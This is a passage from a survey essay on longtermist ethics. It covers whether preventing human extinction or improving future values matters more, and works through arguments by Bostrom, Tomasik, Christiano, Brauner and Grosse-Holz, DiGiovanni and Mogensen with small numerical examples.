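In an emailed reply to Beckstead, Bostrom joked that one can keep weakening a principle until it tells us only to do what is best, at which point an analytic philosopher can rest, "having achieved perfect sterility". He added that maxipok already covers many trajectory changes, such as permanently entering a radically suboptimal state.

His more substantial point was that existential risk is a useful concept to the extent that likely futures divide sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. He thought extinction fitted this picture well, and he also mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible path. Bostrom granted that some things, such as global values and coordination, might vary continuously, and that the long-term outcome might vary continuously with them. If many likely futures were like that, we would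 need a more complicated calculation. *Beyond Existential Risk* later formally tested whether futures do divide into very good and very bad ones.

How much a civilisation's starting path matters depends on convergence. In a simple model, one civilisation starts at 60 per cent of the best possible value and another at 90, and each closes half of its remaining gap to the best every million years. The 30-point difference between them falls below 0.03 points after ten million years and averages about 0.04 points over a billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would add about one point, more than twenty times as much as starting on the better path. If the gap never closed, however, the better path would be worth 30 points, far more than the cut in risk.

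Beckstead agreed that this was the key question. He replied that unless we are highly confident of convergence, the size of the future alone can't make us confident that reducing existential risk is best.

### Spreading one's own values

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, argued in 2013 that even people who want humanity to survive could often do more good, by their own standards, by spreading their values than by trying to prevent extinction. He had mixed feelings about preventing extinction himself, because he feared that space colonisation would create astronomical amounts of suffering.

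His example is Bob, a utilitarian who wants to fill the universe with utilitronium, an arrangement of matter that produces as much pleasure as possible. Most people find this idea pointless or horrible. Let P be the probability that humans colonise space, N the number of people competing to shape the future, and U the number who want utilitronium. Give a universe of utilitronium a value of 1 and every other universe 0. If everyone has an equal chance of getting their way, the expected value for Bob is

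P × U/N.

Since P and U are multiplied together, Bob should work on whichever he can raise by the larger percentage. Tomasik guessed that a multi-million-dollar organisation would be lucky to improve the odds of survival by 0.1 per cent. The same money might increase the number of utilitronium supporters by 1, 5 or 10 per cent, because hardly anyone is recruiting them. Nearly everyone already wants to prevent extinction, if only for their own sake and their children's.

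The advantage shrinks as a cause becomes popular. If 50 million of the 500 million people who shape the future already supported utilitronium, a campaign that won 50,000 more would raise the number of supporters by only 0.1 per cent.

The advantage of spreading values also shrinks if other futures have some value to Bob. Tomasik considered a case with 5,000 supporters among 500 million people, in which an ordinary future is worth one ten-thousandth of a utilitronium one. Spreading values then beats preventing extinction only if it achieves a percentage increase more than 11 times as large, which Tomasik thought it probably would. But if an ordinary future were half as good as a utilitronium one, the increase would have to be about 100,000 times as large, after allowing for what the converts would have done anyway. Tomasik's argument therefore works best for people who hold rare values and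 see very little worth in what everyone else wants.

### When advocacy cancels out

In *Against moral advocacy* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed attempts to make people care more about animals, God or their ancestors in the hope of changing how a distant society uses its resources. He thought success was far-fetched, but his main objection was that it wouldn't be particularly desirable even if possible.

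*Considerations for growing the pie*, a later forum post, quotes some of Christiano's reasons. People with different values can use their resources to enlarge the pie or to take a bigger share of it, and all of them would much prefer a world in which everyone enlarged it. He compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. He said he would often cooperate in such games without any realistic hope that the other player would.

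In a simple example, two groups will each control half of the future's resources if humanity survives. Each rates a future run entirely on its own values at 100, one run entirely on the other group's values at 20, and extinction at 0. Survival is therefore worth 60 to each group. If the chance of survival is 80 per cent, the expected value for each is 48. Each group can fund either a campaign that moves 5 per cent of the future's resources to itself or a project that raises the chance of survival by two percentage points.

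| Group A works on | Group B works on | Expected value for A | Expected value for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Survival | 50.4 | 50.4 |
| Advocacy | Survival | 52.5 | 45.9 |
| Survival | Advocacy | 45.9 | 52.5 |
| Advocacy | Advocacy | 48.0 | 48.0 |

A gains more from advocacy than from survival work whatever B does, and the same is true for B. But if both choose advocacy, their efforts cancel out and neither gains anything. Each would have gained 2.4 if both had worked on survival instead.

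This gives the groups a reason to cooperate, but no way to make each other do it. Tomasik had already suggested building institutions through which people with different values could reach compromises, because he thought one person's choice would have little influence on what the others did. He later added a note to his essay saying that he now found Christiano's case for compromise more persuasive and disagreed with the parts of the essay that encouraged people to defect in prisoner's dilemmas. He still welcomed arguments and thought experiments that help people discover what they really care about.

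The example also assumes that each group would rather live under the other's values than see humanity die out. If A rated B's ideal future at −100, an equal split would be worth nothing to A, so A would gain nothing from a project that made survival more likely. The fear of terrible futures therefore weakens Christiano's case as well as Bostrom's.

Christiano also expected people's values to converge as they reflected on them, because he thought human values did not vary very widely. Suppose reflection has an even chance of leading both groups to the future A now rates at 100, whatever either group does in the meantime. Survival is then worth 80 to A on average, and raising its chance by two percentage points adds 1.6. A's campaign matters only if the groups don't converge, so its expected gain falls from 3.2 to 1.6, assuming B does nothing. The two options are then equally good for A, even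 if A ignores B's interests. *Considerations for growing the pie* similarly suggests that the stakes may be higher in worlds where people converge.

Christiano gave two further reasons against trying to win a larger share. Other people are more willing to support a project they consider good than one that distorts the future at their expense. He also wanted to give some weight to other people's preferences, even if they still differed from his own after reflection.

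### Widening moral concern

In 2018, Jacy Reese Anthis argued that some advocacy escapes these objections. He had co-founded the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how to expand humanity's "moral circle", and he favoured expanding it to cover every being that can feel, including animals and strange artificial minds. He compared this with work to make advanced AI do what its designers intend, which many people in effective altruism considered the best way to prevent extinction.

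He estimated a roughly 5 to 30 per cent chance that powerful beings will never extend their concern to all sentient minds, and called the figure very intuitive. Such beings might use vast numbers of other minds for labour, experiments or entertainment. Partly for this reason, he thought the far future had close to zero expected value, which would make preventing extinction much less valuable.

If the best future is worth 100, the worst −100 and the average surviving future 2, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.02. If humanity is nearly certain to survive, moving one percentage point of probability from the worst future to the best adds about 2, a hundred times as much. Anthis noticed that advocacy could affect outcomes across this whole range, but he gave the point little weight because the range is only twice the gap between nothing and the best future.

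Anthis replied to Christiano that few people are attached to a narrow moral circle. He had never heard anyone object that they liked to keep theirs small. If he is right, no opposing campaign cancels out efforts to widen moral concern. He admitted that people would resist more if asked to include insects or simple computer programs. Many people might also support wider concern in principle but oppose it once it required them to give something up.

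Anthis's evidence that widening moral concern was neglected depended on what he counted. He knew of only one organisation in effective altruism that worked on it explicitly for the sake of the far future, and several that worked on AI. But the leading animal charities had a combined budget of about $7.5 million in 2016, more than the roughly $6.6 million that AI alignment received. He also thought technical research was generally easier than changing society.

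One commenter questioned whether his campaigns would affect the future at all. AI designers with narrow sympathies might still build a system that learned better values than their own. Designers with wide sympathies might still make a fatal technical mistake. And if the designers' views did matter most, campaigning against factory farming seemed an indirect way to change them. Anthis and Paez (2021) later argued for the strategy in an academic journal, in *Moral circle expansion*.

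### Persistence and convergence

By the end of these exchanges, Bostrom and Beckstead agreed that a very large future doesn't settle whether to prevent extinction or improve values. Tomasik's concession showed that one person's calculation can mislead when people with rival values are making the same calculation. The remaining disagreement was largely about how long changes in values last, and whether people who start with different values would eventually agree.

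*Past and future trajectory changes* names stickiness as the first requirement for a trajectory change. A 1 per cent improvement lasting 10,000 years adds only one ten-millionth to the value of a billion-year future. 80,000 Hours' *Promoting positive values* cites significant progress over the last 300 years in campaigns for equal consideration across sex, race and faith. That is good evidence that changes in values can last for centuries, but little evidence about whether they can last for millions of years.

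Tomasik himself thought our values would very likely disappear through drift or competition. He hoped that a single power might arise within a few centuries and preserve its goals indefinitely. Even a 1 per cent chance of locking in values for a billion years gives them an expected duration of ten million years, so the case for advocacy may depend mostly on whether lock-in is possible and who has influence when it happens.

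History gives some reason to doubt convergence. Vinding, in *Beware underestimating the probability of very bad outcomes*, observes that compassionate ideals are old but have spread less than many would have hoped. He once believed that people only needed to hear the arguments, but years of animal advocacy changed his mind. This counts against the idea that good values prevail on their own. It is weaker evidence about what people would conclude with far more time, knowledge and security than anyone has had.

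Philosophers still revise their estimates on this question considerably. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay in Forethought's series, reports that William MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 per cent of what it might be. Arguments about whether people would converge on good values, or reach compromises if they didn't, led him to raise this to 5–10 per cent.

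## Is the survival of our descendants good in expectation? 2018–2022

Nearly every calculation so far has assumed that if humanity survives, its future will be better than nothing. Parfit returned to this assumption in 2011, in the final section of the last book he published in his lifetime, and asked whether the good in the rest of history would outweigh the bad. Mogensen notes that the discussion was brief and inconclusive, but Parfit leaned towards yes because he thought our descendants might make the future very good.

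Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) examined the question in much more detail in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They assumed that what happens over the coming billions of years matters morally, and that we should act on the preferences we would have after ideal reflection. For most of the argument, they also judged futures by total welfare, including that of animals. On these assumptions, nearly all the value or disvalue of survival comes from futures where our descendants colonise space, because those futures contain by far the most beings.

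### Counting the lives of today

Brauner and Grosse-Holz began by imagining that humanity spread to other planets much as it is now. Surveys suggest that most people feel more positive than negative emotions from day to day, and suicide accounts for only 1.7 per cent of deaths in the United States. They concluded that human welfare is probably positive overall, unless the suffering of the worst off is intense enough to outweigh everyone else's happiness. The suicide figure is weak evidence, because we evolved a strong urge to live, many religions forbid suicide, and some people stay alive only for their families' sake.

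Animals make the total much less certain. For every human there are three or four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish. Of all farmed animals, 93 per cent live on factory farms, where their lives are probably not worth living. There are also about 10,000 wild vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders for each human. Most small wild animals have very short lives and die painfully, so their average welfare may well be negative. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expected animals to become rarer relative to humans, partly because meat substitutes will get cheaper, but they admitted that meat consumption per head has grown for more than 50 years.

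The result depends heavily on how much an insect counts. In a model by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, the colonised future came out good when they weighted each being by its number of neurons, and bad when they used the square root of that number. As a simplified example, suppose a human has a million times as many neurons as an insect, 100,000 insects live for each human, and welfare before weighting is +1 for a human and −1 for an insect. Under the first weighting, each insect counts for a millionth of a human, so all 100,000 count for a tenth of a human and the total per human is +0.9. Under the second, each insect counts for a thousandth, so together they count for 100 humans and the total is −99.

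Nobody knows which weighting is right, and changes to several other inputs could flip the sign again. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also pointed out that we would be projecting 200 years of industrial history onto perhaps 500 million years on Earth and much longer elsewhere. People in the past who tried such a projection might have ignored animals or not known that there was a universe to colonise. The tally therefore left the question open, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz turned to what future agents might want.

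### What future agents will want

Future agents will probably have much more powerful tools than we do, so their preferences will largely determine what the universe contains. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argued that these agents will probably care about things we value or are neutral towards. They are very unlikely to see value exactly where we see disvalue. People who want a galaxy full of tortured people are much rarer than people who want one full of happy people. Powerful tools should therefore produce more good than harm on average.

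However, much of the harm people do is a side effect. Farmers adopted factory farming to produce cheap meat, not to make animals suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz thought deliberate efforts would still matter more than side effects. Suppose our descendants spend 1 per cent of their resources on creating good lives, at 1,000 units of value per unit of resources, and the other 99 per cent on projects that incidentally cause 5 units of suffering per unit of resources. The good comes to 10 and the suffering to 4.95, so the total is positive, at 5.05. But if suffering matters three times as much as happiness, the total becomes 10 − 14.85 = −4.85.

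Brauner and Grosse-Holz also expected future agents to have better values than ours, since they will have more time, knowledge and philosophy to draw on. Anthony DiGiovanni disputed this and much else in *A longtermist critique of “The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive”*. He granted that future people may well make better moral decisions than we would, but argued that this doesn't show the result would be better than an empty universe. He gave several reasons to expect otherwise, including that any lasting civilisation will tend to approve of life continuing, whatever suffering that involves, and that the values that spread most successfully need not be the kindest.

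Brauner and Grosse-Holz had argued that competition would select for patience, not ruthlessness. DiGiovanni replied that a patient agent could just as well be a superintelligent sadist with long-term plans. People who worry about the distant future today tend to be altruistic, which is some reason for optimism, but a dictator who expects to live for ever would have selfish reasons to think a million years ahead.

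### The universe without us

If humanity dies out, someone else may colonise the space we would have used. Brauner and Grosse-Holz considered extraterrestrials, a civilisation that evolves from another animal, and an uncontrolled AI that humans built before disappearing. They thought these successors might do worse than our descendants, which would strengthen the case for survival, but if the successors did well, the case would weaken. Suppose our colonisation is worth +100, and without us there is a 50 per cent chance of a replacement worth +60. The universe without us is then worth +30 on average, and our survival adds only 70.

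This consideration matters most to someone who expects human colonisation to be bad, because survival could still be the lesser evil. Let p be the probability that others colonise space if we don't, and let their colonisation be x times as bad as ours. Survival is better only if p × x is greater than 1. If p is 25 per cent, their colonisation would have to be more than four times as bad as ours. DiGiovanni thought even this condition was slightly too easy to meet, because another Earth species would probably need millions of years to reach our level of technology, and aliens might need billions. By then they could reach less of the universe. An AI takeover would involve no such delay, but he guessed, very tentatively, that an AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would.

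The universe may also already contain suffering that our descendants could relieve. To estimate the effect of such efforts, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assumed that future agents would spend 40 times as many resources on aims we would share as on aims directly opposed to ours, and found that survival would reduce suffering overall. DiGiovanni kept the rest of the estimate, lowered the ratio to 10, and got the opposite result. The break-even ratio must lie between 10 and 40, and nobody can estimate the values of distant descendants precisely enough to say whether the actual ratio will be above or below it.

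Brauner and Grosse-Holz's last argument, about catastrophes that humanity survives, is better supported than their others. A severe pandemic or nuclear war is far more likely to kill many people than to kill everyone, and survivors might rebuild a crueller or less cooperative civilisation. Work on these dangers therefore does good even if extinction itself would be no great loss. It also tends to promote peace and coordination between countries, which help with other dangers.

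DiGiovanni accepted much of this, but pointed out that someone who mainly wants more coordination should probably work on it directly. The argument also doesn't apply to AI alignment, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledged, because an uncontrolled AI could plausibly kill everyone instead of leaving survivors to rebuild.

Overall, Brauner and Grosse-Holz judged that efforts to reduce extinction risk range from neutral on some consequentialist views to extremely positive on others. A reader of their article later asked what they thought of DiGiovanni's critique, and Brauner gave feedback on Anthis's *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022), but it is unclear whether either of them changed their mind. Anthis averaged several sets of numerical estimates, adjusted for other people's opinions, and concluded that the expected value of human expansion is not highly positive.

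### Suffering that happiness can't offset

DiGiovanni's main moral objection was that simply adding happiness and subtracting suffering leads to what philosophers call the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Picture a world of 10 billion people with wonderful lives and no suffering, each at welfare level 100. The total is 10¹². Now picture a second world, in which 100 billion people suffer terribly at −100 each, and two quadrillion others have lives barely worth living, at +0.01 each. The total is

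(2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01) − (10¹¹ × 100) = 2 × 10¹³ − 10¹³ = 10¹³.

The second world comes out ten times better. Giving suffering several times the weight of happiness doesn't avoid this conclusion, because adding enough barely good lives can always make up the difference. DiGiovanni therefore preferred views on which no amount of happiness can make up for sufficiently intense suffering.

The Very Repugnant Conclusion is hard to accept, but it concerns a choice between a flawless world and a mixed one, whereas the alternative to survival is extinction. Someone could refuse to trade the flawless world for the mixed one and still think the mixed one, with its quadrillions of tolerable lives, is better than nothing. DiGiovanni therefore also needs to claim that happiness elsewhere can't compensate the people who suffer.

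In 2022, Pilz, Bergman and colleagues defended something like this claim. They had formed a "red team", a group that argues against a thesis to find its weak points, to test Brauner and Grosse-Holz's conclusion. Aaron Bergman, who wrote the section on suffering, said he would refuse a week of the worst possible torture whatever happiness someone offered him in return, and he believed a perfectly rational, self-interested being would refuse too.

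Bergman's point was partly mathematical. Utilitarianism does not require that every amount of suffering can be offset by a finite amount of happiness, though utilitarians usually assume it can. Suppose that offsetting s units of suffering takes 100s ÷ (100 − s) units of happiness. Then 50 units of suffering take 100 units of happiness, 90 take 900, and 99 take 9,900, but no amount of happiness can offset 100.

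The writer Holden Karnofsky had argued from ordinary risks that a finite amount of pleasure can outweigh torture. People go outside for small pleasures despite a tiny chance of being kidnapped and tortured. If a walk is worth a one-in-a-billion chance of torture, it seems that a billion walks should be worth one certain case of it. Bergman answered that people reason badly about tiny probabilities, so their going for walks doesn't show that the risk is worth taking. He conceded that on his view a rational hedonist might never walk to the shop if staying at home were safer. This is a serious problem for his view, since almost every action carries some such risk.

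Critics of suffering-focused views often suspect that these views come from an inability to imagine happiness on a vast scale. DiGiovanni replied that the opposite view may come from bias too. Evolution favours animals that consider their lives worth living, and people may prefer survival because it is the status quo. He asked readers to imagine a world without humans and consider whether it would be wrong for a supernatural being to leave it that way. If not, our horror at extinction may come more from losing what we have than from concern for the welfare of people who never come to exist.

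### Risks of astronomical suffering

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than Earth has ever contained. Such suffering could come from a permanent dictatorship with a large population, an economy that runs on sentient software nobody recognises as able to suffer, or scientists who simulate billions of years of evolution and unknowingly recreate the misery of wild animals.

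DiGiovanni thought such outcomes were plausible because moral progress has failed to prevent similar ones. Someone in 1921 who expected growing compassion to limit human-caused suffering would not have foreseen the enormous growth of factory farming. He expected artificial minds to seem even stranger to us than animals do, so we may take even longer to sympathize with them, although he admitted that it may be too early to judge from present attitudes.

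He used a small calculation to show that even a very unlikely s-risk could matter. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that our descendants spread wildlife, real or simulated, to the equivalent of a million Earths. The expected increase is one Earth's worth of wild animals. For someone who thinks wild lives are mostly bad, that could cancel the benefit of humans surviving to help the animals on this one. But the result is very sensitive to the inputs. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected increase would be a thousandth of an Earth, and survival could easily be better for animals.

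The red team showed that it also matters which species die out with us. If there are 10¹⁸ insects, and human activity has reduced their number by 10 per cent, the average person prevents about 14 million insect-years annually. Anyone who thinks insects' lives are bad should worry about a plague that kills only humans, since insect numbers would recover, whereas a disaster that sterilised the whole planet would end their suffering as well as ours. The estimate is rough, but it shows that even someone with a very gloomy view of nature can't assume that human extinction would reduce suffering.

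Another of DiGiovanni's arguments doesn't require giving suffering extra weight. Even if a good future needs several ingredients at once, as Yudkowsky thought, suffering seems much simpler. A world with nothing in it except intense pain would be terrible, and it needs no second ingredient to be so. Suppose a tenth of surviving futures have all the ingredients and are worth +100. The rest lack one, so their good features count for nothing, and each contains enough suffering to be worth −15. The expected value is

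0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (−15) = −3.5.

If the four ingredients added up, a flawed future would keep 75 of its 100 points and be worth 75 − 15 = 60, and the expected value would be 64. Yudkowsky's view, by contrast, could make survival worse than extinction. The result still depends on how common the best futures are and how much better they are than the rest. One member of the red team thought the extremes favour survival, because it is much easier to imagine a powerful AI deliberately creating as much good as possible than one deliberately creating as much misery as possible.

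DiGiovanni argued strongly against trying to bring about extinction, because violence would discredit the effort to reduce suffering, people should cooperate with those whose values differ from theirs, and an attempt could cause other catastrophes. He recommended reducing s-risks and improving the quality of the future instead.

The red team's members were more favourable to survival than their essay might suggest. Bergman put only a 30 per cent chance on it being good to press a button that lowers the risk of extinction and changes nothing else. For actual work to prevent extinction, he raised this to 75 per cent, mainly because preventing an AI takeover could also prevent an s-risk. Two other members gave 50 and 55 per cent, a third gave 85, and the last gave 95 per cent for extinction caused by AI and 75 per cent for other causes. They had all started with little background in the subject,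 so these figures count for little as expert judgement. If Bergman's two estimates are right, efforts to stop an AI takeover are probably good, but deflecting an asteroid that would kill everyone at once could be a mistake.

### Does every value need someone alive?

In *Existential risk as common cause* (2018), Gavin Leech offered a reason to prefer survival even if these estimates are hopelessly uncertain. He imagined a person who thinks that only art makes life worth living. The extinction of all life would permanently end artistic experience, so this person should want to prevent it. The same reasoning seems to work for friendship, knowledge, justice or almost anything else people value. Leech took many of his examples from Caspar Oesterheld's list of well over a hundred values, and he was 70 per cent confident in the argument.

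Leech added that for preventing extinction to come first, and not just be good, extinction must be fairly likely fairly soon, and we must be able to do something about it. He thought one lifetime spent promoting art could hardly outweigh all the art of the future.

He also listed people to whom the argument doesn't apply. Some care only about themselves or those close to them, and some think life is generally bad. Others want to honour a value more than to promote it, a distinction he took from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A person who honours honesty tells the truth, but need not try to maximise truth-telling in the universe. Leech noted that many followers of Kant and Aristotle think this way, so his exceptions may cover a large share of humanity.

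A commenter pointed out that the argument also works in reverse. Cruelty, injustice and racism also require someone to be alive, so anyone who mainly wants to avoid them has an equally simple reason to favour extinction. Leech answered that few people treat avoiding something bad as their primary value. The commenter thought that even more people care about avoiding bad things, and that the question was how to weigh these against good things. Leech then agreed that most people would expect the good to outweigh the bad. But whether it does is the question Brauner and Grosse-Holz had tried to answer, so the common-cause argument can't replace their estimate.

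The argument works best for values like art, where the worst possible amount is none. Peace is different, because extinction would also end war. Nearly every value requires that someone survive, but many, including art, also require survivors who share them. Suppose survival has a probability of 90 per cent, but there is only a 10 per cent chance that the survivors will care about art. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.001 of the value of an artistic future, while raising the chance that survivors care about art by one percentage point adds 0.009.

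### The option to stop

Extinction is permanent, but a civilisation that survives could in principle decide later to stop expanding, or even to die out peacefully. If we don't know whether the future will be good, it seems sensible to keep humanity going and let better-informed descendants choose. This is called the option-value argument, and it is appealing because it doesn't require a view today about which values are correct.

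Brauner and Grosse-Holz considered the argument weak, even though it favoured their own conclusion. Agents who would give up colonising space for moral reasons must have fairly good values and considerable self-restraint, so if they did colonise, they would probably do it well. Most of the expected harm comes from indifferent or malicious agents, who are the least likely to give up colonising.

Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that our descendants will be careful and produce a future worth +100, and a 40 per cent chance that they will be careless and produce one worth −120. Without any option to stop, survival is worth

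0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−120) = 60 − 48 = +12.

Careful descendants have no reason to use the option to stop, and careless ones rarely would. If the careless always stopped before doing harm, their future would be worth 0 and survival would be worth +60, which is 48 more than without the option. If there is a 5 per cent chance that they stop, the option adds only 0.05 × 48 = 2.4, and survival is worth +14.4.

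The option matters more when the starting estimate is close to zero. If the careless future were worth −160, survival would be worth −4 without the option, and a chance of stopping of just over 6 per cent would make it positive. That chance is fairly low, but a regime that spreads misery across galaxies might not reach it, because it would need to notice the harm, care about it, and persuade everyone able to continue that they should stop.

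Careful descendants could also use the option if they learn something we don't know. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the expansion they plan would be worth −200, and a 90 per cent chance that it would be worth about +133, which averages to the +100 above. If they find out in time and stop if the value is negative, their future is worth 0.9 × 133 = 120 on average. Survival as a whole is then worth 0.6 × 120 − 48 = +24, twice the original figure, though the gain comes from people who were already likely to do well.

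Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, likewise found little option value in preventing extinction, and credited the argument to earlier work by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, among others. The objection is stronger if colonisation starts early, because even careful people on Earth who change their minds may have no way to call back settlers who have left for distant stars.

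## Reasons for survival other than the sum of welfare, 2012–2024

Brauner, Grosse-Holz and most of their critics valued the future by adding up welfare, though some gave suffering extra weight. Many philosophers reject this method, often because it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. If the survival-first view depended on total utilitarianism, it would be no more plausible than that theory. Mogensen thinks it is hard to be confident in any one theory of population ethics, so he examined what several theories imply about extinction.

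### Totals, averages and critical levels

Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far, each with a lifetime welfare of 5. If humanity survives, another trillion people will live, each with a lifetime welfare of 2. Their lives will be worth living, but worse than those lived so far.

Total utilitarianism favours survival, because total welfare rises from 0.5 to 2.5 trillion. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding the results. If the critical level is 3, each new life, with welfare of 2, counts for −1, so the future is worth minus one trillion and extinction would be better. Average utilitarianism divides total welfare by the number of people who ever live. It also favours extinction, because the average falls from 5 to about 2.3 (2.5 trillion ÷ 1.1 trillion).

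Whether future lives go well depends heavily on what the survivors care about and how they treat each other. The table shows the effect of survival at different levels of welfare per future life.

| Welfare of each future life | Change in total welfare | Change in value with a critical level of 3 | New average (5 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 trillion | −4 trillion | −0.5 |
| 2 | +2 trillion | −1 trillion | 2.3 |
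| 4 | +4 trillion | +1 trillion | 4.1 |
| 6 | +6 trillion | +3 trillion | 5.9 |

A total utilitarian can favour survival under any regime that gives people lives worth living on balance. A critical-level utilitarian needs a better regime than that, and an average utilitarian needs one that improves on the past. So giving up total utilitarianism can make the survivors' values more important, because whether survival is good at all can then depend on those values, even when every life is worth living. Values also matter to the total utilitarian, since raising welfare from 2 to 6 makes the future three times as valuable.

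One reason to adopt a positive critical level is to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because adding a life barely worth living would make the outcome worse. Another is that it favours one long life over two shorter ones with the same total welfare. With a critical level of 3, one life at welfare 10 counts for 7, while two lives half as long, each at welfare 5, count for 4 together.

Mogensen applies this theory to a future predicted by the economist Robin Hanson, in which the economy consists of minds copied from human brains. Most of the workers are "spurs", copies that exist for only minutes or hours. Such short lives would presumably fall below any critical level high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, so Hanson's future looks like a moral catastrophe on this theory, though a total utilitarian might think it very good. Hanson expects the economy to select for minds that accept sometimes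 being spurs, so whether this future comes about would depend partly on what these minds are willing to do.

Average utilitarianism's verdict depends on whether the average includes past animals. Most creatures that have ever lived were wild animals, and their lives may have been bad on average. If the example includes ten trillion past animal lives at welfare −1, the average before the future begins is about −0.94. Adding a trillion new lives at welfare 2 raises it to −0.68, so average utilitarianism then favours survival. Even a trillion lives at −0.5 would raise it slightly, to −0.90.

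Average utilitarianism comes about as close as any of these theories to the strong form of the survival-first view. It implies that humanity's survival could improve the world even if the survivors made each other's lives worse than nothing, as long as those lives raised the average. But better lives would raise the average more, so values would still matter. Most population ethicists think this result counts heavily against average utilitarianism. Parfit imagined sadistic tyrants who make most people's lives far worse than nothing, and who truthfully promise that any children these people have will suffer slightly less. Average utilitarianism implies that having the children would be better.

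The public may find it less absurd than philosophers do to add miserable people to a population when this raises average welfare. Mogensen and his colleagues found that people tended to approve of this when they compared concrete populations. When the researchers asked about it abstractly, the average answer was 3.31 on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good), slightly below the neutral point of 4.

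Variable value theories are a compromise between total and average utilitarianism. They multiply average welfare by a number that grows with the population but eventually levels off. They therefore closely resemble total utilitarianism when few people have lived and average utilitarianism when very many have.

### Suffering, neutrality and equality

According to negative utilitarianism, the outcome with less suffering is better, however much happiness the other contains. Suppose each of the trillion lives at welfare 2 consists of 3 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. Survival then adds a trillion units of suffering, which the 3 trillion units of happiness do not offset. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that a negative utilitarian should welcome a weapon that could kill all of humanity instantly and painlessly.

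Mogensen points out that the negative utilitarian case for human extinction overlooks animals, which would go on suffering without us. Strictly, negative utilitarianism favours the end of all beings that can suffer, and human extinction alone might not reduce suffering. A negative utilitarian could even want humanity to survive, if our descendants would relieve more suffering in nature than they experienced or caused. They would have to be unusually compassionate and avoid creating suffering on an astronomical scale, so on this view the case for survival depends almost entirely on our descendants' values.

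Under the procreation asymmetry, the trillion extra lives at welfare 2 are neutral. Mogensen extends the example of Afryea and Beom-seok to a future in which some people are miserable. Afryea again starts alone at welfare 5, and adding Beom-seok and a third person, Csaba, both at 1, doesn't make the outcome worse. Lowering Beom-seok to −1 and raising Csaba to 5 then seems to be an improvement, because Csaba gains 4 and Beom-seok loses only 2. If it is, the final outcome can't be worse than Afryea living alone, even though Beom-seok's life is not worth living. The trade would be much harder to defend if most people were in Beom-seok's position. Whether most people would be depends partly on who runs the future.

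Mogensen uses similar reasoning against the philosopher David Benatar, who argues that it would be better if there were no more people. Benatar thinks the pain in a life counts against starting it, but the pleasure doesn't count in favour. He grants that a life of mild pleasure and no pain, say 1 unit of pleasure in each of two periods, is no worse than never existing. But a life with 5 units of pleasure in one period and 1 unit of pain in the other seems better than the mild life. If it is better, it can't be worse than never existing, so a life can contain some pain without being a net harm.

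Equality can also count against survival if the badness of inequality is the sum of all the gaps between people. Each of the trillion future people is 3 units worse off than each of the 100 billion in the past, which makes 10²³ new unequal pairs, even if the future people are all equal to one another. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius suggests also counting each equal pair as good. The trillion future people would form about 5 × 10²³ equal pairs among themselves, so survival might then be good for equality. But that depends on the survivors remaining equal, since a rigid caste system would replace many of the equal pairs with unequal ones.

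### Higher goods and excellence

Some philosophers keep the total but measure welfare in two parts. A life can be written as (a, b), where a is the amount of higher goods, such as understanding, creativity and autonomy, and b is the amount of ordinary pleasure. The better population is the one with the greater total of higher goods, and pleasure only breaks ties. A thousand lives at (1, 0) are then better than a trillion at (0, 100), which avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

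Mogensen notes that this theory could help the case for survival, because it implies that no number of lives at (0, −1) can outweigh one life at (1, 0). American farms produced nearly nine billion broiler chickens in 2007. If such chickens' lives are only barely not worth living, the best human lives could outweigh any number of them. That is a big assumption, since some people think broilers have the worst lives of all farm animals.

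The same rule would assign very little value to descendants who stopped caring about higher goods. A trillion contented minds at (0, 100) would be worth less than one thoughtful person at (1, 0). This resembles Yudkowsky's fear of a pleasant but empty future, though the theory still adds up each good rather than requiring all the ingredients to be present.

Perfectionism is the view that excellence has value in itself, whether or not it makes anyone happier. Parfit's believers in ideal goods held this view. In Thomas Hurka's version, the good is the development of capacities central to human nature. Nobody can develop a capacity to a degree below zero, which may suggest that a longer history could never be worse on this view.

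But Hurka thinks that averaging excellence is more plausible than adding it up. Mogensen illustrates this with Francis Ford Coppola, whose film career would arguably have been a greater achievement had he stopped after *Apocalypse Now* in 1979. If we read the figures of 5 and 2 in the worked case as levels of achievement instead of welfare, a trillion mediocre lives lower the average to 2.3. A perfectionist might therefore prefer a short and brilliant history to a long and comfortable one. On Hurka's account, the first proof of a theorem is also worth the most, and repeating it eventually adds nothing. A very long future would then lower the average even if people kept trying, unless the supply of new achievements is vast.

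Parfit's remark that the highest achievements matter most suggests a different rule, ranking histories by their best moments. Survival could never make the world worse by this rule, since later events can't undo past achievements such as Bach's music. It would make the world better only if someone eventually surpassed the best of the past, which is unlikely in a civilisation that doesn't care about art or science.

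Perfectionism is also hard to apply to descendants whose nature has changed. In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, the Eloi are small, childlike people of the distant future who have lost most human abilities because life became too easy. If excellence means fulfilling one's own nature, the Eloi may be doing as well as they can. Mogensen finds this hard to believe, and a perfectionist who wants to avoid this conclusion needs to judge the Eloi by a standard taken from people more like us.

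### Conserving what already exists

The other reasons for survival don't depend on scoring whole populations. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with more valuable ones. This conservatism is about value, not politics. He thought we can value a thing for being that particular thing, or for its special relation to us, and not only for the amount of value in it. On this view, a museum has a reason not to burn a Fra Angelico painting to make room for a slightly better one.

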